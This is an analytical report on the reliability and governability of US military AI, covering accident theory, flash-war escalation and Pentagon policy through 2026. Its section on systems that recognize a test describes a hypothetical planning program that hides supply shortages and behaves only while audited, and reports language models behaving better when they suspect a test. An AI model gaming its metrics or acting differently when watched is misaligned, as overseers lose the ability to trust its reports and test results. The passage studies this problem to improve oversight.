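The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These technologies are dangerous because they are both complex, so their parts can affect one another in ways nobody expected, and tightly coupled, so trouble spreads from one part to the next before people can work out what is happening.

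Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, retold it step by step:

1. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor.
2. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, so their water could not get through. A repair tag hid the light that would have warned the operators.
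3. The reactor shut itself down, as its designers intended, but its core was still hot and the pressure rose.
4. A relief valve opened to let off steam and then stuck open. Its indicator light failed too, and a third of the water in the core escaped.

All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one. Nobody died, but the cleanup cost $1 billion. Each fault was simple and preventable, and several safety devices worked. A tester checking the parts one by one would have had no particular reason to try this combination.

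Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, thought such weapons would have the same weakness. He gave the example of eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down when the planes crossed the international date line. The line's location was well known, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software. Scharre also reported that rigorous testing could cut coding errors to 0.1 to 0.5 per 1,000 lines. At that rate, the F-35 fighter's 20 million lines of code would still contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors.

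Scharre's main concern was how much damage a weapon could do before anyone stopped it. A faulty drone that carries eight missiles and fires one a minute would hit about three wrong targets if a supervisor needed three minutes to notice and intervene. Without a supervisor, it could fire all eight, and 50 drones with the same fault could fire 400. People also make mistakes, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same one at the same moment. Scharre concluded that people should stay involved in each attack where possible, mainly to limit the damage when something fails.

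The best reply comes from organizations that run dangerous technology for years with very few serious accidents. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, summarized studies of nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and the electrical grid. Researchers had found five habits in these "high-reliability organizations":

- They study every failure and near miss, and treat a long period without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
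- They employ people with different kinds of expertise, who will interpret the same event differently.
- They always have a small group watching how the whole system is behaving.
- They practice improvising solutions to surprises.
- They let anyone raise an alarm and halt operations.

Perrow thought managers of complex, tightly coupled systems faced contradictory demands, because they would need central control to act fast and local freedom to handle surprises. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes how high-reliability organizations manage both by leaving decisions to the people on the spot but giving everyone the same goals, training and concern for safety. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Perrow did not consider every disaster inevitable and blamed some on serious failures of management.

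The military has some experience of this kind. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Dietterich, citing a book by Scharre, reports that the Navy then adopted high-reliability practices on ships with the same Aegis defense system. Dietterich wanted organizations to use AI in high-risk settings only if they could work this way. Face recognition gave police in South Wales 2,451 false alarms and 234 correct matches at 15 public events. An officer facing an armed suspect could not manage that many false alarms, though a team with time to check each one could.

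Neither side can fully prove its case. Perrow's theory does not predict when an accident will happen, so a long safe record cannot refute it. The optimistic view rests on organizations that researchers chose because they had not yet had a disaster. That view is even harder to support for weapons, because aircraft carrier crews launch planes constantly and learn from it, whereas a military may go years without using an autonomous weapon against a real enemy. Unlike the staff of a power plant, an enemy will also look for ways to make the system fail, and testers can only guess which ones.

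Perrow's theory is a stronger objection to the reliable principle than to the governable one. The Defense Innovation Board expected AI systems to fail, sometimes "in surprising ways", and wanted a means of stopping them when they did. Designers can also loosen the coupling by giving a drone fewer missiles, a smaller area or a pause between shots. These measures limit the harm from a fault even if nobody finds it.

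### Danger between armed forces

In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), former Navy secretary Richard Danzig warned about the pursuit of military superiority. He argued that the United States seeks superior technology largely to deter its enemies, but deterrence discourages deliberate attacks and does nothing to prevent accidents. Rivals soon acquire similar technology, often with lower safety standards and less money for safety. More systems then interact in more ways, and an accident in one country can hurt another.

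The outbreak of the First World War, Danzig's historical example, did not require the railways to malfunction. According to Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), railways and telegraphs let governments mobilize huge armies quickly, so each had a reason to move before the others. When the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia without involving France, his generals said that changing the plan would throw the army into chaos.

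Danzig expected "little and declining benefit" from keeping a person in the loop, because that person would depend on computers for nearly all the relevant information. He may have been too pessimistic. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov judged that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles, and reported a malfunction. He was right, since the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds rather than launches. But Petrov had at least a few minutes to decide, and a reason to doubt the computer that was independent of its data.

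People might not have even those minutes in a "flash war", where opposing automated systems escalate faster than people can react. The Defense Innovation Board used that term and warned, in language close to Perrow's, about "emergent effects of tightly coupled systems". It also noted that countries might find it harder to read each other's signals or to tell who was behind an attack by AI.

The board wanted leaders to have "off-ramps", meaning political or diplomatic ways out of a growing crisis. These take time, so it looked for ways to slow the machines down. Its model was the stock market's automatic trading halts, known as circuit breakers. It suggested three military equivalents:

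- **Limits on force.** A system could use only certain weapons, or only so much force, without further permission.
- **Decoupling.** Engineers could separate AI systems used in cyber operations, so that a false alarm in one would not set off a counterattack by another.
- **Layered authorizations.** Each more dangerous step would need its own approval.

Circuit breakers do not stop markets from falling suddenly. Exchanges already had breakers for the whole market before the 2010 flash crash, and regulators added breakers for individual stocks afterward. Scharre reports that the new breakers halted trading more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. No one could impose even these halts on two countries at war.

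Suppose two countries' machines answer every attack with one 50% stronger, and each answer takes two seconds. An attack of strength 1 grows to about 58 after ten answers, or 20 seconds. If only one side limits its attacks to strength 10, the fighting levels off, with that side sending 10 and receiving 15 each time. The limit prevents a much larger battle, but the side that adopted it is losing. Its commanders would be under pressure to raise the limit, and each country would prefer the other to adopt one first.

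The board's principle applied to systems showing unintended behavior, but each machine in this example does what its owner intended. The word "escalatory" at least gave engineers a reason to consider the effect on an opponent, until the department deleted it in 2020.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* proposes a treaty that would require every country to build circuit breakers into its military AI. These would pause or reduce offensive operations if the number of combatants, fronts or types of weapon grew too fast, but leave surveillance running. The paper concedes that an aggressor might stay just below the threshold and that defenders could suffer short-term defeats. Inspectors would also have to check that no country had secretly removed its breakers, which would be hard because software is easy to copy and change.

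In the board's defense, it was advising one department on its own AI and could not set rules for China or Russia. It did recommend research on commitments that would benefit several countries. Danzig wanted to go further and work with rivals on shared reporting systems, contingency plans, norms and treaties. He compared this to Cold War arms control, which was slow and imperfect but in his view made the world safer. Limits on American systems would make a flash war less likely or less severe, but removing the danger would require an agreement between governments.

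### Systems that recognize a test

An AI system can also pursue the wrong goal competently enough to pass its tests. Suppose the Army rewards a planning program for reducing the number of supply shortages that units report. The program might learn to delay the reports instead of sending more supplies. If it could tell when auditors were checking its figures against warehouse stock, it might stop the delays during the audit and resume them afterward.

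*Preparing the Military for a Role on an Artificial Intelligence Battlefield* (CNAS, 2019), a commentary on the principles, took "reliable" to mean that a system does what people programmed it to do. But engineers don't program a trained system's goals line by line. They choose the data and rewards, then have to infer from its behavior what it has learned.

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and independent researchers reported that advanced language models could often distinguish a test from real use. Some models wrote in their reasoning that a situation looked artificial or was probably a test. In some experiments, models behaved better when they believed this, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere. Recognizing a test is not evidence of a hidden plan, because a model may just notice that a scenario is implausible.

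A system that recognizes when it is being tested can greatly distort the results. Suppose the Army will accept one harmful action in 1,000 uses, and a system would actually commit one in 100. If it recognizes 99% of test cases and behaves perfectly in those, testers will see a failure only about once in 10,000 trials. Normally, 2,995 trials without a failure would show with 95% confidence that a system met the Army's limit, but this one would have about a 74% chance of getting through them all without failing. If it recognized every test case, running more trials of the same kind would not reveal the problem, as it could with an ordinary small sample.

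The Defense Innovation Board did not discuss this possibility, although it knew that a system could have the wrong goal or learn to disobey. Its proposed field checks with hypothetical cases might not help, because a model that recognizes tests might recognize these checks too.

The problem affects some military AI more than others. Software that only labels vehicles in pictures has no evident way to detect a test, so ordinary tests remain useful. For more capable systems, a failed test is still evidence of a real problem, and testers can build cases from real records, hide the signs of a test and compare the results with behavior in service.

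A physical cutoff on a weapon would still work, but a cutoff wouldn't show whether a planning program's advice is honest. To find that out, people would have to check the program's work against evidence it does not control, such as a count of warehouse stock, and keep checking for as long as they use it. The reliable principle already requires assurance throughout a system's life. If a system can recognize tests, the department would have to rely less on the approval test and more on these later checks.

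## Did the principles change what the Pentagon did?

The principles led to new policies, testing guidance and software tools. But there is no well-known public case of the Department of Defense stopping or withdrawing a system because it violated the reliability or governability principle. The principles had the most force over autonomous weapons, after the department revised Directive 3000.09 in 2023. Since 2025 the department has cut the staff of its independent test office by about half and made speed its priority. The 2020 principles appear to remain in force, but have much less influence than in 2022.

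### From principles to a plan

Defense Secretary Mark Esper signed the principles on 21 February 2020, three days before the department announced them. His signature turned the board's advice into policy for the whole department, including the armed services. But he did not create a step at which an official could reject a system for failing a principle.

In the defense authorization act for 2021, Congress told the Secretary of Defense to assess whether the department could ensure that the AI it bought was ethically and responsibly developed. The assessment did not require individual systems to pass a review.

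In May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, the new administration's deputy secretary of defense, reaffirmed all five principles in a memorandum. She listed six areas of work, including governance, staff training, "warfighter trust" and checking requirements, which testing depends on. She also had the AI center run a working council with members from across the department.

Hicks signed a longer plan in June 2022, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway. It had 64 tasks, each assigned to an office. The department would build a testing framework that combined live monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and reports from users. A new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which absorbed the old AI center, coordinated the work.

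The plan bound the officials it assigned tasks to, but it bound contractors only if their contracts included the same duties. The department mostly checked its own progress. The Defense Innovation Unit, a small office that buys commercial technology for the military, had gone further in 2021 with worksheets for its own AI projects. Developers had to define the task and a measure of success, estimate possible harm, and plan how to roll the system back if it went wrong. The worksheets covered much of the reliability and governability principles, but they applied only to that unit's projects.

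In June 2023, GAO auditors reported that the Pentagon still had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI, more than three years after Esper's memorandum. That December, GAO reported that the department had not fully defined or identified its AI workforce, which made it hard to tell whether it had enough specialists to test the AI it bought.

### The 2023 weapons directive

The department reissued Directive 3000.09 on 25 January 2023. The new version kept most of the 2012 rules on testing, interfaces and senior review, and added that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be consistent with the five principles. This was probably the strongest legal footing the principles ever had inside the department, because the senior officials who had to approve some weapons now had to consider a policy that included the principles.

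Officials played down the revision. One told DoD ManTech, the department's manufacturing technology program, that it was "a clarification, not a major change". Breaking Defense quoted Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, attributing the timing to "DoD bureaucracy". He said the department had to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. He also said the policy banned no particular weapon and did not cover science and technology work. A laboratory could therefore experiment with an autonomous weapon before any senior official reviewed it.

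The main new body was an Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, with members from the department's policy, research and acquisition offices. Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) that the group collects the information senior reviewers need, while the reviewers still make the decision. The group has no veto, but its work could make reviews quicker and more consistent.

The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic and Human Rights Watch criticized the department for deleting several references to "loss of control" when it revised the directive in 2023. They preferred the word "control" because it covers both a person's judgment and the physical act of stopping a weapon. The department had made a similar change in 2020, when it removed "human or automated" from the governability principle. The 2023 directive did still address weapons that behave in unintended ways.

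In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) wrote that Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite a requirement for a human in the loop "that doesn't even exist". The directive instead requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force. A commander can meet this standard by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then selects its own targets.

### The declaration for other countries

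The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a conference in The Hague in February 2023. Other countries began to endorse a revised text that November, and more than 50 had done so by the end of 2024, though China and Russia had not.

The declaration's wording is very close to the department's. Countries that endorse it agree that military AI should have explicit, well-defined uses and be rigorously tested within those uses over its whole life. They also agree to have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration usefully adds that owners of systems that keep learning should make sure critical safety features have not degraded.

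The declaration is not legally binding. Nobody inspects the countries that endorsed it, and each decides for itself what counts as rigorous. The declaration did bring the board's ideas into the defense ministries of American allies, which was one of the board's aims in 2019, but it had no direct effect on rivals, whose weapons matter most in a flash war.

### What became of the board's recommendations

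Seven of the board's twelve recommendations in 2019 bore closely on testing, risk or turning the principles into practice. The department carried out some of them well, at least on paper:

| Recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|
| Adopt the principles formally | Esper did so in February 2020 |
| Define benchmarks for reliability | Test guidance lists things to measure, but the department has published no common pass marks |
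| Strengthen AI testing | New test manual and guidebook, and shared software for testing image models |
| Develop a way to manage AI risk | A toolkit with a risk guide came out in November 2023, but for most projects it was voluntary |
| Research the security of AI | DARPA continued its work on defenses against spoofing |
| Ensure that projects apply the principles | The working council and the toolkit, both relying mainly on self-assessment |
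| Hold a yearly conference on AI safety, security and robustness | The department held general AI symposiums, but no yearly safety conference is publicly known |

The Pentagon made progress on testing. Five years after MITRE complained about missing tools, engineers could download open-source test software that the department had paid for. Two of Michael McQuade's priorities fared less well. The method for managing risk became mostly optional, and the yearly conference seems to have lapsed or never started.

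The operational test office adapted too, making the testing of "weapon systems designed to change over time" one of its five goals in 2022 and issuing its manual on AI at the end of 2024. But its yearly reports assess individual weapons programs, not how well the department follows the principles, so readers cannot use them to count how many AI systems met the reliability standard.

### Did the principles ever stop a system?

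The closest thing to a documented case comes from the Defense Innovation Unit. Bryce Goodman, who helped write its worksheets, said in 2021 that not every project passed and that there had to be an option to say the technology was not ready. He was describing proposals that went no further, rather than systems withdrawn from troops.

The Army also amended a document in 2019, after press reports about a project to automate targeting on armored vehicles, to say that the work had to follow Directive 3000.09. It did so months before the board's vote, and there is no sign that it changed the design.

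The lack of a public case in which the principles changed a weapon is weak evidence that they had no effect, because the department does not publish the results of its reviews. DefenseScoop (2023) found that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through, were going through or would go through the 3000.09 process. The department would be unlikely to announce that it had rejected a weapon. Engineers may also have added a cutoff or narrowed a task early in a project, when the change was easy to make and nobody had a reason to record why.

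Outsiders can tell that the principles changed what program managers had to write down, but they cannot say with any confidence how often that changed what the managers built. Some legislators may know more, because Congress has since required regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

### Fewer testers

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support. The office oversaw more than 200 programs, so the average rose from roughly two programs per staff member to more than four.

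Hegseth said a review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and he estimated savings of more than $300 million a year. His argument resembled the advisory panel's 1993 complaint. It has some merit, because each armed service has its own test organization, and these organizations did most of the testing.

The services want their own weapons to succeed, though, and the Javelin test that exposed a serious fault happened only because the independent office insisted on it. The cuts also came at a bad time for AI, five months after the office had issued its AI manual, when somebody had to find out whether programs could follow it.

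Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would go further and cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

### A new meaning for "responsible AI"

Between 2020 and 2022, "Responsible AI" meant the five principles and the plan for carrying them out. In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, under the heading "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", Hegseth used the phrase to demand models without "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers, and without suppliers' limits on lawful military use. He ordered new benchmarks for objectivity and told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts.

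Objectivity is somewhat related to reliability, since a model that slants its answers is systematically wrong. But a model could be objective about politics and still mistake a tractor for an armored vehicle. Hegseth's passage on responsible AI does not address such errors or switching a system off. Elsewhere in the strategy he wrote that the department must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". This put speed ahead of safety, whereas the board had treated the two as aims that good engineering could reconcile.

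He did not publicly cancel the 2020 principles, but he told the chief digital and AI officer to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, which leaves room to rewrite the principles quietly. The best evidence that they survive is the weapons directive. The January 2023 version, which incorporates the principles, was still in force in mid-August 2026, according to the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*.

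The principles are probably still binding where the directive applies. For uses outside it, such as an analyst's chatbot or a maintenance program, they depend on a 2020 memorandum that the department's leaders no longer promote.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The "any lawful use" policy soon led to a fight over reliability. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude was the first commercial large language model authorized for classified networks. In February 2026 Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its stated reason for keeping the weapons safeguard was that the best current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person.

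The administration began replacing Claude, canceled Anthropic's federal contracts and declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued. The Pentagon's chief technology officer argued that it was not democratic for a company to limit how the military used AI.

The two sides were partly arguing about different questions. Elected leaders have a much better claim than a supplier to decide which lawful weapons a country should have. But whether a language model can distinguish soldiers from civilians is a factual question that elections and contracts can't settle. Under the 2020 reliability principle, the department would answer it by defining the use and testing the model for it. Neither side has published tests of Claude for this use that would show who was right.

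OpenAI reached an agreement with the department afterward. The Lieber Institute, a law of war center at West Point, notes that the agreement refers to existing policy requirements for human control. The department can rewrite its own directives, so how much protection this gives depends partly on whether later policy changes would affect the contract.

The dispute also led to the best-known case of the department dropping an AI system. The department dropped it because the supplier insisted on a limit, not because the system had failed a test.

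### What NSPM-11 requires

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. Jack Shanahan, the AI center's first director, told Freedberg there was "absolutely no question" that it came from the Anthropic dispute. The memorandum centers on adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability, and applies to the intelligence agencies as well as the military.

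Trump replaced a Biden memorandum that the law firm Crowell & Moring dates to October 2024. A framework that came with that memorandum required agencies to assess the risks of high-impact AI and test it in realistic conditions. Trump also rescinded the "associated guidance", so agencies were without those minimum rules until something replaced them.

The new memorandum is far from silent on safety. Under the assurance heading, AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and agencies must carry out rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. Trump also defined the four adjectives, which the department had not done for its own principles in 2020:

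| Term | Definition in NSPM-11 | Compared with the 2020 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system performs "as required, without failure, under given conditions" | Restores the conditions of use, which the department had shortened to "uses" |
| Robustness | It keeps up a level of performance in varied circumstances, even outside its intended conditions | Goes further, since the 2020 text covers only defined uses |
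| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and results and take corrective action | Does not mention deactivation, though corrective action could include it |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives | Has no equivalent in the 2020 text |

Steerability, the most interesting addition, concerns a system's goals, which the Defense Innovation Board had treated as a detail of performance measurement. In principle, it brings the policy closer to addressing misalignment than either of the board's safety principles did. But nobody has a dependable test for steerability in a large trained model, and no number of trials could establish that a system will work "without failure".

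The memorandum's clearest rule about switching AI off is aimed at suppliers. Agencies must make sure that no company or adversary can disable a system that troops depend on, degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Commanders have good reason to want this, because a manufacturer could otherwise turn off a defensive battery during an attack. The rule on changes also helps reliability, since test results apply only to the tested version. But a company that discovers a dangerous fault may need approval before it can correct it.

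Several of the orders had deadlines:

- By 3 September, a new Directive 3000.09, which the department must then review every year.
- Also by 3 September, a policy on AI in national security systems, and a plan for computing resources that should include an AI test range if Congress provides the money.
- By 3 October, a joint strategy for AI risk and assurance, and standard methods for testing and verification.

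Kane and Chaudhry's complaint that no office has to do the assurance work is slightly unfair, because Trump assigned senior officials, including the Secretary and the director of the National Security Agency, to write the methods, though he assigned no one to run the tests. The methods may also stay secret, since the officials have to publish them only "where appropriate", and no outside party can go to court to enforce the memorandum.

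Readers disagreed about how much weight to give the safety language. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promised "clear lines of accountability" alongside faster adoption. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) called the references to civil liberties "lip service". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a move from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first", which fits the order of the pillars and most of the deadlines.

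### The directive that was due in September

It is unclear whether the department issued the new weapons directive on time, or at all. The January 2023 version was still on the official list three weeks before the deadline, and no replacement was publicly known by early December. Any new version's requirements for testing and deactivation are therefore unknown.

If the new directive dropped the reference to the five principles, they would lose their strongest influence over actual weapons. The department could also widen the directive's scope. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Under the older definitions, a program that proposes 1,000 targets for people to approve is not an autonomous weapon, even if they have very little time to review each one.

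Liang reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense act of June 2026 would write some of the rules into law and make the 3000.09 review a legal requirement. Weapons would need a way for operators to supervise them and intervene or end an attack, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how they chose their targets. The department would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

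The Senate committee's draft is more exact than the governability principle, which never specified who must be able to stop a system. The repository would help fill the gap in metrics that RAND found in 2019. The committee also assigned the operational test office to check that weapons work against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon was asking to cut that office's budget. The House committee's version was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate's text would become law.

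### How fast is too fast?

Critics sometimes underrate the case for speed. AI companies now release improved models every few months, so a year-long approval process leaves troops with an old model, which may well make more mistakes than the new one. Delay can also get people killed directly, if better software would have spotted an ambush or a school. And American testing requirements don't bind an enemy. In NSPM-11, Trump accused rivals of using military AI with "little regard for appropriate human oversight".

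These arguments work best for software whose mistakes people can catch, and are weaker for weapons. A new model may perform better on average but have rare failures that are worse or simply different. If a fleet adopts the model within weeks, the whole fleet will be exposed to those failures at once.

The strategy's 30-day target for adopting new models allows enough time to approve a model for a few harmless jobs, but not for everything. At the pace of the earlier maintenance-log example, two people could test a model on one narrow task within the month. Testing it on fifty such tasks would take nearly 80 people working full time, and the next model might arrive before they had finished.

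The department also cannot rely on human approval to make up for thin testing. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI shortens the time anyone has to step in. John Hawley had already reached a similar view about Patriot crews.

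The pressure for speed is still growing. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone programs together. Its organizers want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The milestones Vincent describes cover guidance to the services, careers in robotics, new legal powers and the choice of a commander, but not testing. The organizers wrote that if Congress does not pass the necessary law in time, the Secretary can delegate his existing powers.
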